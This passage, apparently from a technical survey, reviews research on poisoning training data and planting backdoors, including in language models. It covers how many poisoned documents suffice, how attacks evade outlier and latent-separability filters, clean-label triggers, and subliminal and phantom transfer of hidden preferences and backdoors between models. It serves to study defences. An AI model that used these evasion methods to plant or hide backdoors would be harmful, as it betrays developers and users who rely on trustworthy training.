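Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with up to 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion. Frontier models are far larger. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens would be nearly 40 times the size of the largest one in either study, so applying the figure of 250 documents to it assumes that the pattern holds well beyond the range tested. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attacks were still becoming more successful at the largest size they tested. They also point out that many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality text after pretraining, and nobody knows how well a backdoor would survive it.

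Developers also often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The highest ratio Souly and colleagues tested was about 40, and they used it only for their two smaller model sizes. If dilution starts to matter at higher ratios, their experiments would not have shown it.

Both studies count the poisoned documents that a model trains on, but an attacker can only publish documents and hope that developers collect them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that earlier work on pretraining largely ignored whether planted text survives crawling and data selection. If only one planted page in a hundred got through, an attacker who needed 250 documents in the training data would have to publish 25,000. That would take much more work, but 25,000 pages is still only about a hundredth of the 2.1 million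 that make up 0.1% of a monthly crawl.

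## Whether poisoned examples can be told apart from honest ones

Developers already discard much of the web text they collect, such as spam and duplicates, and could try to discard poisoned text too. Suppose a collection of a billion documents includes 1,000 poisoned ones, and a filter removes 90% of the poisoned documents but also 1% of the honest ones. The filter discards about ten million honest documents and leaves 100 poisoned ones. Losing 1% of such a large collection does little harm unless the losses fall mainly on rare subjects or dialects. But people cannot check the filter by reading what it discarded, because only about one in 11,000 of those documents is poisoned.

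A hundred documents were too few for the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250, so this filter might have stopped their attack. An attacker who expects a filter can send more, however. If $k$ poisoned documents must survive a filter that removes a share $r$ of them, the attacker has to submit

$$n = \frac{k}{1-r}$$

To get 250 poisoned documents past a filter that catches 90% of them, an attacker must submit 2,500, or 2.5 million if the filter catches 99.99%. These figures overstate the attacker's task, because they are calculated as if the filter missed poisoned documents at random. Real filters miss certain kinds of document, and an attacker who finds one of those kinds can make all 250 documents of that kind.

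### Why a detector needs an assumption

Better engineering can help a filter remove a larger share of poisoned examples, but Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no filter can detect backdoors in general without some outside knowledge.

1. *The detector sees only the data.* It receives pictures and labels, without any record of how they came about.
2. *A planted trigger and a natural feature can produce the same data.* An attacker can choose as a trigger something that honest pictures might also contain.
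3. *Identical data get identical verdicts.* A detector must therefore either flag the natural feature as an attack or let the attack through.
4. *Only an assumption can break the tie.* The developer has to assume something about what honest data look like, or about what attackers do.

To show that the second step is realistic, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Someone who likes photographing cats in hats could have produced a similar dataset innocently. Some triggers exist without any tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 models predict "deer".

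The pasted hats looked only somewhat realistic, so a careful reviewer might have noticed this attack. Khaddaj and colleagues expect better photo editing or an image generator to solve that problem for the attacker. Their argument also allows for detectors that catch many real attacks. Anyone who assumes that honest photographs rarely have a yellow square in the corner can find 500 pictures that do. Statisticians can make such assumptions precise for simple measurements. If they assume that honest errors follow a bell curve, for example, they can prove how well a filter works, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs or web text.

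### If the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues then propose an assumption that an attacker cannot easily violate. They treat a trigger as one feature among many, where a feature is anything that a picture either has or lacks. Let $g(k)$ measure how strongly a model favours the given label on pictures with a certain feature, after training on exactly $k$ other pictures that have it. The strength of the feature is the difference that one more picture makes:

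$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

The trigger has no effect on a model trained without poisoned pictures, but it controls the output of a model trained on all of them. At some number in between, adding one more poisoned picture must therefore make a large difference. For this reason, the researchers assume that the trigger is the strongest of all the features that occur in the same number of pictures. A stronger natural feature would make a better backdoor than the one the attacker planted.

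They also assume that the effect of training on a set of pictures is roughly the sum of the pictures' individual effects. If both assumptions hold and the trigger is stronger than other features by a sufficient margin, a certain search provably returns exactly the poisoned pictures. The search is NP-hard, which means no fast general method for it is known, so the researchers used an approximation without this guarantee. For each attack, they estimated the effects of individual pictures by training 100,000 small networks, each on a random part of CIFAR-10.

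They then removed the most suspicious 10% of the pictures (20% in one case), retrained, and compared the results with those of older filters. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for unusual groups in a network's internal responses. Inverse self-paced learning assumes that training on poisoned examples does not help a model classify honest ones. For five of the eight attacks, the table shows accuracy on test pictures with the trigger added. On pictures without the trigger, models trained on the unfiltered data scored about 87%.

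| Labels of poisoned pictures | Poisoning rate | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong | 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Correct, pictures altered to be harder | 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Correct, pictures altered to be harder | 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
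| Correct, trigger added only | 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new filter brought accuracy back to between 83% and 85% for all eight attacks, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better on six of the attacks but much worse on the one in the last row.

The main assumption failed at first for the attack in the second row. The networks were trained on half of the dataset, which already contained so many poisoned pictures that one more made no difference, so the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Training the networks on 30% of the data solved the problem. But the researchers noticed the problem by comparing their estimates with a list of the poisoned pictures, and a developer would not have that list.

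### Filters that look for outliers

Most simple filters rely on poisoned examples looking unusual. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five of them on linear classifiers, which add up weighted features to choose between two classes. Two discard points too far from the average of their class. The other three discard points that are far from their neighbours, do not follow the main patterns of variation in the data, or are fitted badly by a trained model. None of the earlier attacks that the researchers tried got past these filters.

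"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" describes attacks designed to get past filters that remove suspicious training data. One such filter discards points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, but an attacker can put six copies of a point in the same place, so that each copy has five neighbours at distance zero. Filters based on averages over the whole dataset are harder to fool this way, so the attacker instead searches for the most damaging points that the filter would still accept. Despite the filters, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam detector from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier for film reviews from 12% to 29%.

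These are worst-case figures, since the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The results also carry over poorly to deep learning. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) note that attacks meant to lower overall accuracy mostly work on simpler models, because a large network can memorise the outliers and still classify clean data correctly.

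A filter can do more harm than the poison. In the example of the rod, ten honest reports between 9.5 and 10.5 centimetres have a mean of 10.0. If an attacker adds three reports of 10.3, the mean rises to 10.07. A developer who suspects three bad reports might keep the ten values that lie closest together. That removes three honest reports (9.5, 9.6 and 9.7) and raises the mean to 10.21, which triples the error.

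Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found this effect in models that predict numbers, such as the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and weighs damage against the risk of detection. The researchers tested three defences. TRIM repeatedly refits the model to the examples it already fits best, another reduces the influence of large errors, and the third removes examples that pull the model in unusual directions. When the attacker prioritised stealth, the model performed worse with most of these defences than with none, and neural networks fared no better than linear models.

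Stealthy poison, which stays close to the honest data, does less damage per example. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider attackers who can compensate by adding more of it, for instance by taking over many sensors that share a security flaw. Their defence, BayesClean, assesses each point using the uncertainty of the model's predictions. It improves on older defences when there is a lot of stealthy poison, and the developer does not have to guess how much there is.

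### Traces that poison leaves during training

A developer can also train a network on the suspect data and look for traces of a backdoor in its behaviour. The network's internal responses to pictures in the attacker's target class often form two groups, because it recognises the honest pictures by their content and the poisoned ones by the trigger. Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on this separation, but in the table they often failed even against attacks that were not designed to avoid it.

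Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that many published attacks produce the two groups, and then designed attacks that suppress them. Their attacker leaves the correct labels on some of the pictures with the trigger, so the network cannot rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the rest of the picture. This would normally weaken the backdoor, so the attacker puts faint or partial versions of the trigger in the training pictures and uses the full trigger to attack the trained network. Earlier attacks that hid the separation mostly required control of the whole training process, but these require control of only a small part of the data.

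Poisoned examples tend to be easy to learn. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the average loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than on honest ones for all nine attacks tested. For six of them, it was almost zero after two passes through the data. The network learned stronger backdoors faster, so strengthening a backdoor can make its poisoned examples easier to detect. However, some attacks that work on the network's internal features slowed this learning. Averages can also hide poisoned examples whose loss stays high, and a filter that discards the examples a network learns fastest will miss them.

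Another method multiplies all the pixel values in a picture by numbers from 2 to 12 and checks whether the model's answer changes. It relies on the assumption that a trigger will still determine the answer as the picture gets brighter. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, found exceptions among both poisoned and honest pictures. Pixel values have a maximum, so some triggers vanish or blend into the background, while dark objects in honest pictures can remain recognisable. Pal and colleagues developed a version that concentrates on the part of the picture where the trigger seems to be.

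They also compared twelve earlier defences and found that all of them needed either some data known to be clean or a threshold set by hand. Setting the threshold often means guessing how much of the data is poisoned.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

Human reviewers can recognise a wrong label once a filter flags it. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to rank 50,000 training pictures by how well they fitted their labels. Of these, 100 had been poisoned with a trigger and usually a wrong label. The 300 worst-fitting pictures included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random sample of 300 would include fewer than one on average. An attacker who wants to pass this kind of inspection has to keep the labels correct.

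Adding a trigger to correctly labelled pictures does not work well. When Turner and colleagues did this to a quarter of the pictures in a class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network that can recognise a bird by its shape can classify the picture without learning the trigger. They therefore altered the pictures slightly before adding the trigger, so that the pictures were hard for another network to classify but still looked like birds to a person. With 75 such pictures, or 0.15% of the dataset, the success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. These success rates exclude test pictures that belonged to the target class.

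Their attacker knew the type of model and the training procedure, although weaker versions of the attack worked with less knowledge. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label backdoor for which the attacker needs only typical examples of the target class and poisons 0.05% of the training set. Goldblum and colleagues describe similar backdoors for text, in which the poisoned training sentences contain none of the words in the trigger, so a search for the trigger would find nothing.

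Poisoned examples with correct labels are hard for people to spot, but software can sometimes detect them. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that filters based on a model's internal responses often detect mislabelled poison most easily. Khaddaj and colleagues found results that partly contradict this. Spectral signatures, one such filter, almost completely undid two of the clean-label attacks they tested, but barely helped against mislabelled pictures at a poisoning rate of 5%. A filter that flags examples the model fits badly would miss the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, because the loss on their poisoned pictures was similar to the loss on clean ones throughout training, and often much lower.

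### Triggers that nobody planted

Even a perfect filter would not guarantee a model without backdoors. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 downloaded models trained normally on clean data. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing tools for finding planted backdoors detected at most 65 of them.

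One of these triggers, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture, made a standard network put 94% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures into one class, while a patch planted in another model covered 4.6% of the picture. The word "tomatoes" reversed the verdict of a model that judges the tone of film reviews on 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data. They could remove the ones they studied by retraining, with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy.

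Natural backdoors make sabotage harder to prove, because a developer who finds a trigger cannot conclude that anyone planted it. But they are less convenient for an attacker than planted ones. Tao and colleagues assume that the attacker has the finished model and can search it for weaknesses, whereas someone who poisons the data can choose the trigger in advance and never needs to see the model.

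### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers can now ask a language model to read every training item and reject anything suspicious, but this catches a harmful item only if something in it looks suspicious. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found an exception they called subliminal learning, in which a "student" model can pick up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on text the teacher generated, even though the text has nothing to do with the trait.

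*You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait. A student model trained on the remaining numbers named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than it had before the training.

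The effect seems to depend on the student and teacher models having started from the same weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem by Cloud and colleagues about such pairs. A single, sufficiently small training step on the teacher's writing, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The trait need not be encoded in any particular number or word, so there may be nothing for a reviewer to find.

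Gisler and colleagues tested this with ordinary sentences. A teacher model with a preference for one animal paraphrased statements about other subjects, and a second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The student's preference still rose by 19 points for dolphins and 11 for eagles, but the effect was small for wolves and elephants and not statistically significant for owls. When the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins instead, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 18 points.

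A backdoor can be transferred in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer in French if a prompt contained a woman's name. The teachers did so on 95.5% of such prompts. Students trained on the teachers' number sequences did so on 23.5%, and they never answered other prompts in French.

Two conditions limit what an outsider could do with this. The students in the main experiment learned from the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next number, and someone who only publishes text does not supply those probabilities. Training on the numbers alone took 50 times as much data, and French answers peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5%. The student also had to share the teacher's base model. In another experiment, a teacher that was good at counting letters more than doubled the accuracy of a student built on the same base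 model, but had no measurable effect on a student from another model family.

### Filters against hidden preferences

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) modified subliminal learning so that it also works between different models. They told a teacher model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer general questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it, and trained other models on the rest, which looked like short, ordinary answers.

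The researchers tried eleven defences that act on the data. One filter used a language model that had been told the attack's target and method and shown examples, but it flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned items. Filters based on word frequency flagged about 4–5%. These results were no better than chance, because filters of the same two kinds wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset. Both kinds had caught every poisoned item in a conventional backdoor dataset.

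The result was poor partly because Draganov and colleagues had already used the same language model to filter their poisoned data. An attacker can do this too, and the examples that remain will pass a similar filter.

The attack success rate was the share of 50 questions about favourites that the trained model answered with the target. With Reagan as the target and GPT-4.1 as the model, the rate was 80% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data. It was still 64% after the informed language model filtered the data, and 60% after another model paraphrased every answer. A classifier trained on actual poisoned examples stopped the attack for only one of four targets.

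Unlike the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, this attack depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean items had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean items. Most of the tests used entirely poisoned data. The attack is therefore a danger mainly when one untrusted source supplies a large part of a fine-tuning dataset, and much less so when an attacker controls a few pages in a web crawl. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoning. Some of the answers their filter removed contained British expressions such as "bin liners", so the poisoned answers may share a faint style that people or better software could learn to recognise.

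Egan and colleagues show that a developer can sometimes find a hidden trait without knowing what it is. They have one teacher write several datasets on different tasks, train a copy of the same base model on each, and compare how the weights change. The changes needed for a particular task vary between datasets, while the teacher's trait should push the weights in nearly the same direction every time. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary, the method estimates the direction of the trait as

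$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

so that directions in which the changes vary a lot count for less. Exaggerating the change in that direction made the trained model mention the favourite animal in unrelated answers, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the model's other abilities. The method relies on the trait being more consistent across datasets than any useful skill. It also always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait, so a person has to interpret the result.

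### What detection can and cannot do

A detector that assumes nothing about honest data or the attack cannot pick out the planted examples in every possible dataset. The proof assumes that the detector sees only the data. Two identical datasets can have different histories, so a developer who knows who supplied each item, or has another copy of the originals, may be able to tell apart cases that no filter could. A small set of trusted data also helps, as it did for Turner and colleagues.

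If a developer can do without some of the data, selecting a set of honest examples is easier than finding all the poison. Pal and colleagues point out that in a dataset with 45,000 honest and 5,000 poisoned examples, it is easier to correctly pick out a tenth of the honest examples than a tenth of the poisoned ones, because there are so many more honest examples. A small, carefully selected set can then serve as the trusted data that many filters need. This still requires some way to recognise honest examples, and it favours typical ones over rare ones.

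Filters can also make an attack harder without stopping it. When Turner and colleagues made their trigger less visible, 75 poisoned pictures were no longer enough for the attack to work, but 300 were. Supplying the extra pictures is only a small obstacle for someone who can upload freely, but it is a larger one when every contribution carries the contributor's name.

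## What the best possible defence would have to compute

A developer whose filter misses some of the poison can still try to train in a way that limits the harm. The optimal defence is the procedure that does best against the worst allowed poisoning. Finding it means solving three nested optimisation problems, and theorists have proved that even two nested problems can be very hard to solve. This difficulty is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because neither the developer nor the attacker needs a perfect solution.

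### Three nested problems

The attacker looks for the poison that best serves their goal once the developer has trained on it. Cinà and colleagues write indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks in roughly the same form:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; G(\theta^*) \qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\, L(D\cup P,\,\theta)$$

Here $D$ is the honest training data, $P$ is a set of poisoned examples, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains every such set that the threat model allows. The right-hand part is ordinary training, a search for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest total loss $L$ on the honest and poisoned data. The result is the trained model $\theta^*$, and $G$ measures how well that model serves the attacker. In an indiscriminate attack, $G$ is the model's loss on clean test data. In a targeted attack, $G$ is high if the model gives the attacker's answer on the chosen input and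 still gets everything else right.

The developer has to choose a training procedure $T$ from the set $\mathcal{T}$ of all those they could use. A procedure includes the type of network, the loss function and any filter. If $T(D\cup P)$ is the model it produces, the optimal defence solves

$$\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; R\big(T(D\cup P)\big)$$

where $R$ measures the harm the model does. $R$ has to include ordinary mistakes, since otherwise the best procedure would be one that ignores its data. Training is still an optimisation inside $T$, so there are three levels. The developer also moves first and sees only the mixture of $D$ and $P$, so the procedure has to work for every honest dataset that could plausibly lie behind it.

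### Why each step is expensive

The only exact way to test a candidate poison is to train a model on it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, so an attacker who may change two labels has about $10^{11}$ options. At one minute per training run, trying them all in turn would take more than 190,000 years. With ten label changes, there are about $10^{50}$ options.

An attacker who alters pixels instead of labels can do better than trial and error by calculating which small change to the poison would help most. But the poison affects $G$ only through the trained weights, so the attacker needs to know how those weights would shift. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, give the general formula, which for this problem becomes

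$$\frac{dG}{dP} = -\,\nabla^2_{P\theta}L\,\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}L\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta G$$

The first factor is how the poison changes the training gradient, and the last is how each weight affects the attacker's success. The attacker has to invert the matrix between them, which has an entry for every pair of weights. For a network with ten million weights, the matrix has $10^{14}$ entries and would fill about 400 terabytes. Early attacks that replaced training with the equations its solution must satisfy took time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, according to *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021), so doubling the number of weights made them eight times slower.

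Later methods avoid the matrix. One traces the effect of the poison back through the steps of a training run, but its simplest form has to store the weights at every step. Mehra and Hamm instead merge the two levels into one objective, with a penalty that grows the further the weights are from a solution of the training problem. This needs much less memory. But they prove only that the method approaches a point that meets certain conditions for an optimum, and that point may be far from the best poison.

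Training may also have more than one solution, even with a simple loss. In the example of the rod, every value between 9.9 and 10.1 centimetres minimises the sum of plain distances to the ten honest reports. Someone hoping for a high result could assume that the calculation returns 10.1, or prepare for it to return 9.9. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, call these the optimistic and pessimistic versions of a two-level problem and point out that the problem may be ill-posed without such a choice. A deep network has a vast number of solutions, and which one a training run finds depends on chance. This is why changing only the random seed made such a difference in the *SilentCall* experiments.

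When two solutions are almost equally good, a tiny change to the poison can switch training from one to the other, so the attacker's success can jump. Bolte and colleagues proved that the outer objective can have almost any shape, including jumps, even if both objectives are smooth. The usual way to avoid this is to assume that the inner problem has a single lowest point, which is true for some simple models but not for deep networks.

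### How hard the general problems are

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. One example is deciding whether a crossword has a solution, since a filled-in grid is easy to check. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every NP problem, and an NP-complete problem is both NP and NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast general method for any NP-hard problem.

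Mehra and Hamm cite a 1991 proof by Bard that two-level problems are NP-hard even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one quadratic. A computer can quickly solve a linear problem, or a quadratic one that curves upwards in every direction, so the difficulty comes from nesting one inside the other.

Some nested problems are probably harder still. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether some $x$ passes a quick check. One level up, the task is to decide whether some $x$ passes for every possible $y$. Bolte and colleagues showed that two-level problems built from polynomials are at least as hard as this second kind. *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026) proves that two-level problems with linear objectives and whole-number variables are exactly as hard, even if the player who moves first controls only a fixed number of variables. Problems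 with three alternating levels, like the developer's, belong naturally to a third kind, according to *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023). If the three kinds differ, as most experts believe, the software that companies use to solve large NP-complete problems in scheduling and logistics can handle the harder kinds only if they are rewritten as enormously larger problems.

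These theorems concern broad classes of problems, and none of them proves that defending a neural network is as hard as the hardest problem in its class. They also assume that the inner problem is solved exactly, whereas a real developer runs a fixed program for a fixed time and keeps the resulting weights. If the random seed is fixed too, anyone with enough compute for one training run can check a proposed poison, which puts the attacker's problem in NP and lowers the developer's problem by one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

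### Vertex cover on a triangle

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a dataset's robustness to a simple kind of poisoning is hard to compute. The attacker can change only labels and wants one particular input to get a particular answer. The victim uses a linear classifier, which answers "+" if the weighted sum of the features is zero or more and "−" otherwise. The attacker knows this, but not how the victim chooses the weights. The paper defines robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the attacker's answer on the chosen input. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete.

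The proof translates vertex cover, an NP-complete problem, into a poisoning problem. A vertex cover of a network of points and lines is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line. A triangle with corners A, B and C needs two points, because any single corner leaves the opposite side uncovered. Each corner becomes a training example labelled "−", and each side becomes one labelled "+". The first three features record which corners are involved, and the fourth marks the sides. The attacker wants the answer "−" for an input that has only the fourth feature.

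| Example | Features | Honest label | Score with weights (−1, −1, −1, 3) | Label after the attack | Score with weights (3, 3, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | − | −1 | **+** | 3 |
| Corner B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | − | −1 | **+** | 3 |
| Corner C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | − | −1 | − | −1 |
| Side AB | (1, 1, 0, 1) | + | 1 | + | 5 |
| Side BC | (0, 1, 1, 1) | + | 1 | + | 1 |
| Side AC | (1, 0, 1, 1) | + | 1 | + | 1 |
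| Attacker's input | (0, 0, 0, 1) | none | 3 | none | −1 |

The first set of weights fits the original labels and outputs "+" for the attacker's input. After the attacker changes the labels of A and B, which form a vertex cover, the second set fits every label and outputs "−" for the same input.

One change is not enough. Whichever label the attacker changes, at least one side and both of its corners keep their honest labels. If this side is BC, the weights for B and C must be negative, because those corners are still labelled "−", and the fourth weight must be negative to give the attacker's answer. But the score of side BC is the sum of these three weights, and its honest label requires that the score not be negative. The attacker therefore needs exactly as many label changes as the triangle needs corners in a vertex cover.

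Gupta and colleagues also let the classifier add a constant to every score, but they overlook a consequence of this in their published proof. With all four weights at 0.5 and a constant of −1, the corners and the attacker's input score −0.5 and the sides score 0.5. The attacker then gets the desired answer without changing any labels. Adding three examples labelled "+" whose features are all zero fixes the proof. Unless the attacker changes all three of those labels, the constant cannot be negative, and the argument works as before. For larger networks, adding as many such examples as there are points is enough, so the theorem holds.

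A fast general method for measuring robustness would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. But the theorem is about finding the exact minimum. A simple rule finds a vertex cover at most twice as large as the smallest one by repeatedly picking an uncovered line and adding both its ends to the cover. An attacker who can change twice the minimum number of labels can thus quickly find a successful attack even on the datasets built to prove the problem hard.

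### Estimates for real datasets

NP-hardness means that no known method is fast on every dataset, but real datasets may be much easier than the worst ones. Gupta and colleagues wrote a program that computes an upper and a lower bound on the robustness. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the attacker's input to the data with the desired label, trains a classifier, and counts how many original labels that classifier gets wrong. Changing those labels would be enough for the attack to succeed. For the lower bound, the program splits the data into small parts, finds the exact minimum for each, and adds up the minimums. The robustness cannot be smaller than this sum, because a single classifier for the whole dataset makes at least the minimum number of errors in each part.

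They ran the program on 15 datasets with up to 80,136 training examples. On an ordinary eight-core computer, each upper bound took less than two minutes on average and each lower bound less than four. The table shows average bounds for five of the datasets. The last column shows how often a classifier gave the attacker's answer after the researchers made the changes behind the upper bound and retrained it.

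| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Attacker's answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.7 | 38.2 | 55% |
| Clothing, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 98% |
| Tweets, by word content | 18,000 | 7.7 | 4,256 | 100% |
| Census records, by income | 80,136 | 87.2 | 2,542 | 33% |

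Changing the labels of two handwritten zeros to "4" was enough for some linear classifier to fit the labels and read a particular third zero as a 4. Ordinary training would not necessarily choose that classifier. Across all the digits, the retrained classifier gave the attacker's answer only 17% of the time.

The upper bounds can also be far too high for an attacker who knows how the victim trains the classifier. They include every label that the new classifier gets wrong, even those that any linear classifier would get wrong. On a set of film reviews, the average upper bound was 1,758 label changes. An older program that uses knowledge of the victim's training method proposed only 67 changes on average, though these worked 61% of the time, compared with 99% for the changes counted by the upper bound.

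An upper bound mostly helps an attacker, since it comes with a list of labels to change. A developer needs the lower bound, which averaged less than one label change on 11 of the 15 datasets. In the census data, the lower bound was above 500 for 5% of the test records and zero for at least half of them. A developer could learn that some predictions are hard to attack, but would learn nothing about most of them.

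For some models, the exact answer is easy to compute. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) and *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) replaced the two-level problem with a single one for very wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler kind of classifier. That problem was still NP-hard, and the method for label changes could handle only a few hundred training examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) then identified a condition that removes this difficulty. If the training procedure limits the influence of each example strongly enough, every example gets the same weight whatever its label, and the prediction becomes a vote in which each training example counts according to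 its similarity to the new input.

The best attack on such a vote is to change the labels of the examples that contribute most. If six examples contribute 4, 3, 3, 2, −1 and −2 towards "cat", the total is 9. Changing the label of the first turns 4 into −4 and lowers the total to 1, and changing the second lowers it to −5. Turning the answer into "dog" therefore takes two changes. A computer can do this calculation for all 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, where the answers for some test pictures are guaranteed to stay the same under up to 1,000 label changes. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and limiting the influence of each example can reduce accuracy.

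Small changes to the question can make it hard again. With more than two classes, finding the fewest label changes that lead to any wrong answer is still quick, but finding the fewest that lead to one particular wrong answer is NP-hard. NP-hardness applies to a particular question about a particular kind of model, so a developer who can choose the model can sometimes choose one that makes the question easy.

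### Attackers with limited computing power

The attacker's problem is hard too, but a developer may not be able to rely on attackers failing to solve it in time, as cryptography does. An attacker needs only one poison that works, and can test it by training a model. A developer who wants a guarantee has to rule out every poison in $\mathcal{P}$, and there may be no short proof that all of them fail.

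Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that limiting the attacker to efficient computation does not restore safety in general. Suppose a developer trains on $m$ honest examples drawn at random, and the resulting model gets a certain input wrong with probability $\mu$. An efficient attacker can raise that probability to $\rho$ by replacing, on average, at most

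$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{m\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

of the examples. The replacements all have correct labels, so checking labels would not reveal them.

The attacker watches the examples arrive one at a time. For each one, they estimate the probability that the model will make the desired mistake by repeatedly completing the dataset with random honest examples and training on each version. The attacker replaces an example if some replacement would raise this probability by at least a small amount $\tau$, or if the example itself would lower it by more than $\tau$. A probability cannot rise above one, so the attacker makes only about $1/\tau$ replacements. The remaining honest examples still raise or lower the probability, but by at most about $\tau$ each. These random changes largely cancel out, so over $m$ examples they shift the probability by only about $\tau\sqrt{m}$. To keep this shift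 smaller than the initial probability $\mu$, the attacker sets $\tau$ to roughly $\mu/\sqrt{m}$, and so makes about $\sqrt{m}/\mu$ replacements.

With a million training examples and an initial error probability of 10%, raising that probability to 99% takes at most about 46,000 replacements, or 4.6% of the data. With 100 million examples, it takes at most about 460,000, or 0.46%, because the number of replacements needed grows more slowly than the dataset.

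The bound is much less worrying for inputs that the model almost always gets right. At an initial error probability of 1%, the attacker may need to replace 46% of a million examples, and at 0.1% the formula gives more examples than the dataset contains. The proof also assumes that the training procedure uses no randomness and that the attacker can inspect and replace any example, which someone who owns a few websites cannot do.

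"Efficient" here means only that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. The attacker must still train many models for each of the $m$ examples, so this particular attack is impractical against models that take a lot of compute to train, such as large language models. The theorem nevertheless rules out a general guarantee based on the attacker's limited computing power.

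Limited computing power can hurt the developer as well. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody cite a 2017 proof that no method in a broad family of efficient learning methods can learn from poisoned data as accurately as a learner with unlimited computing power could.

### How attackers approximate

Practical attacks avoid repeated training. *Poison Frogs* describes one that works when the developer takes an existing network and retrains only its last layer. The attacker alters a training picture slightly so that the fixed part of the network represents it almost exactly as it represents the target picture. The retrained layer then tends to give both the same label.

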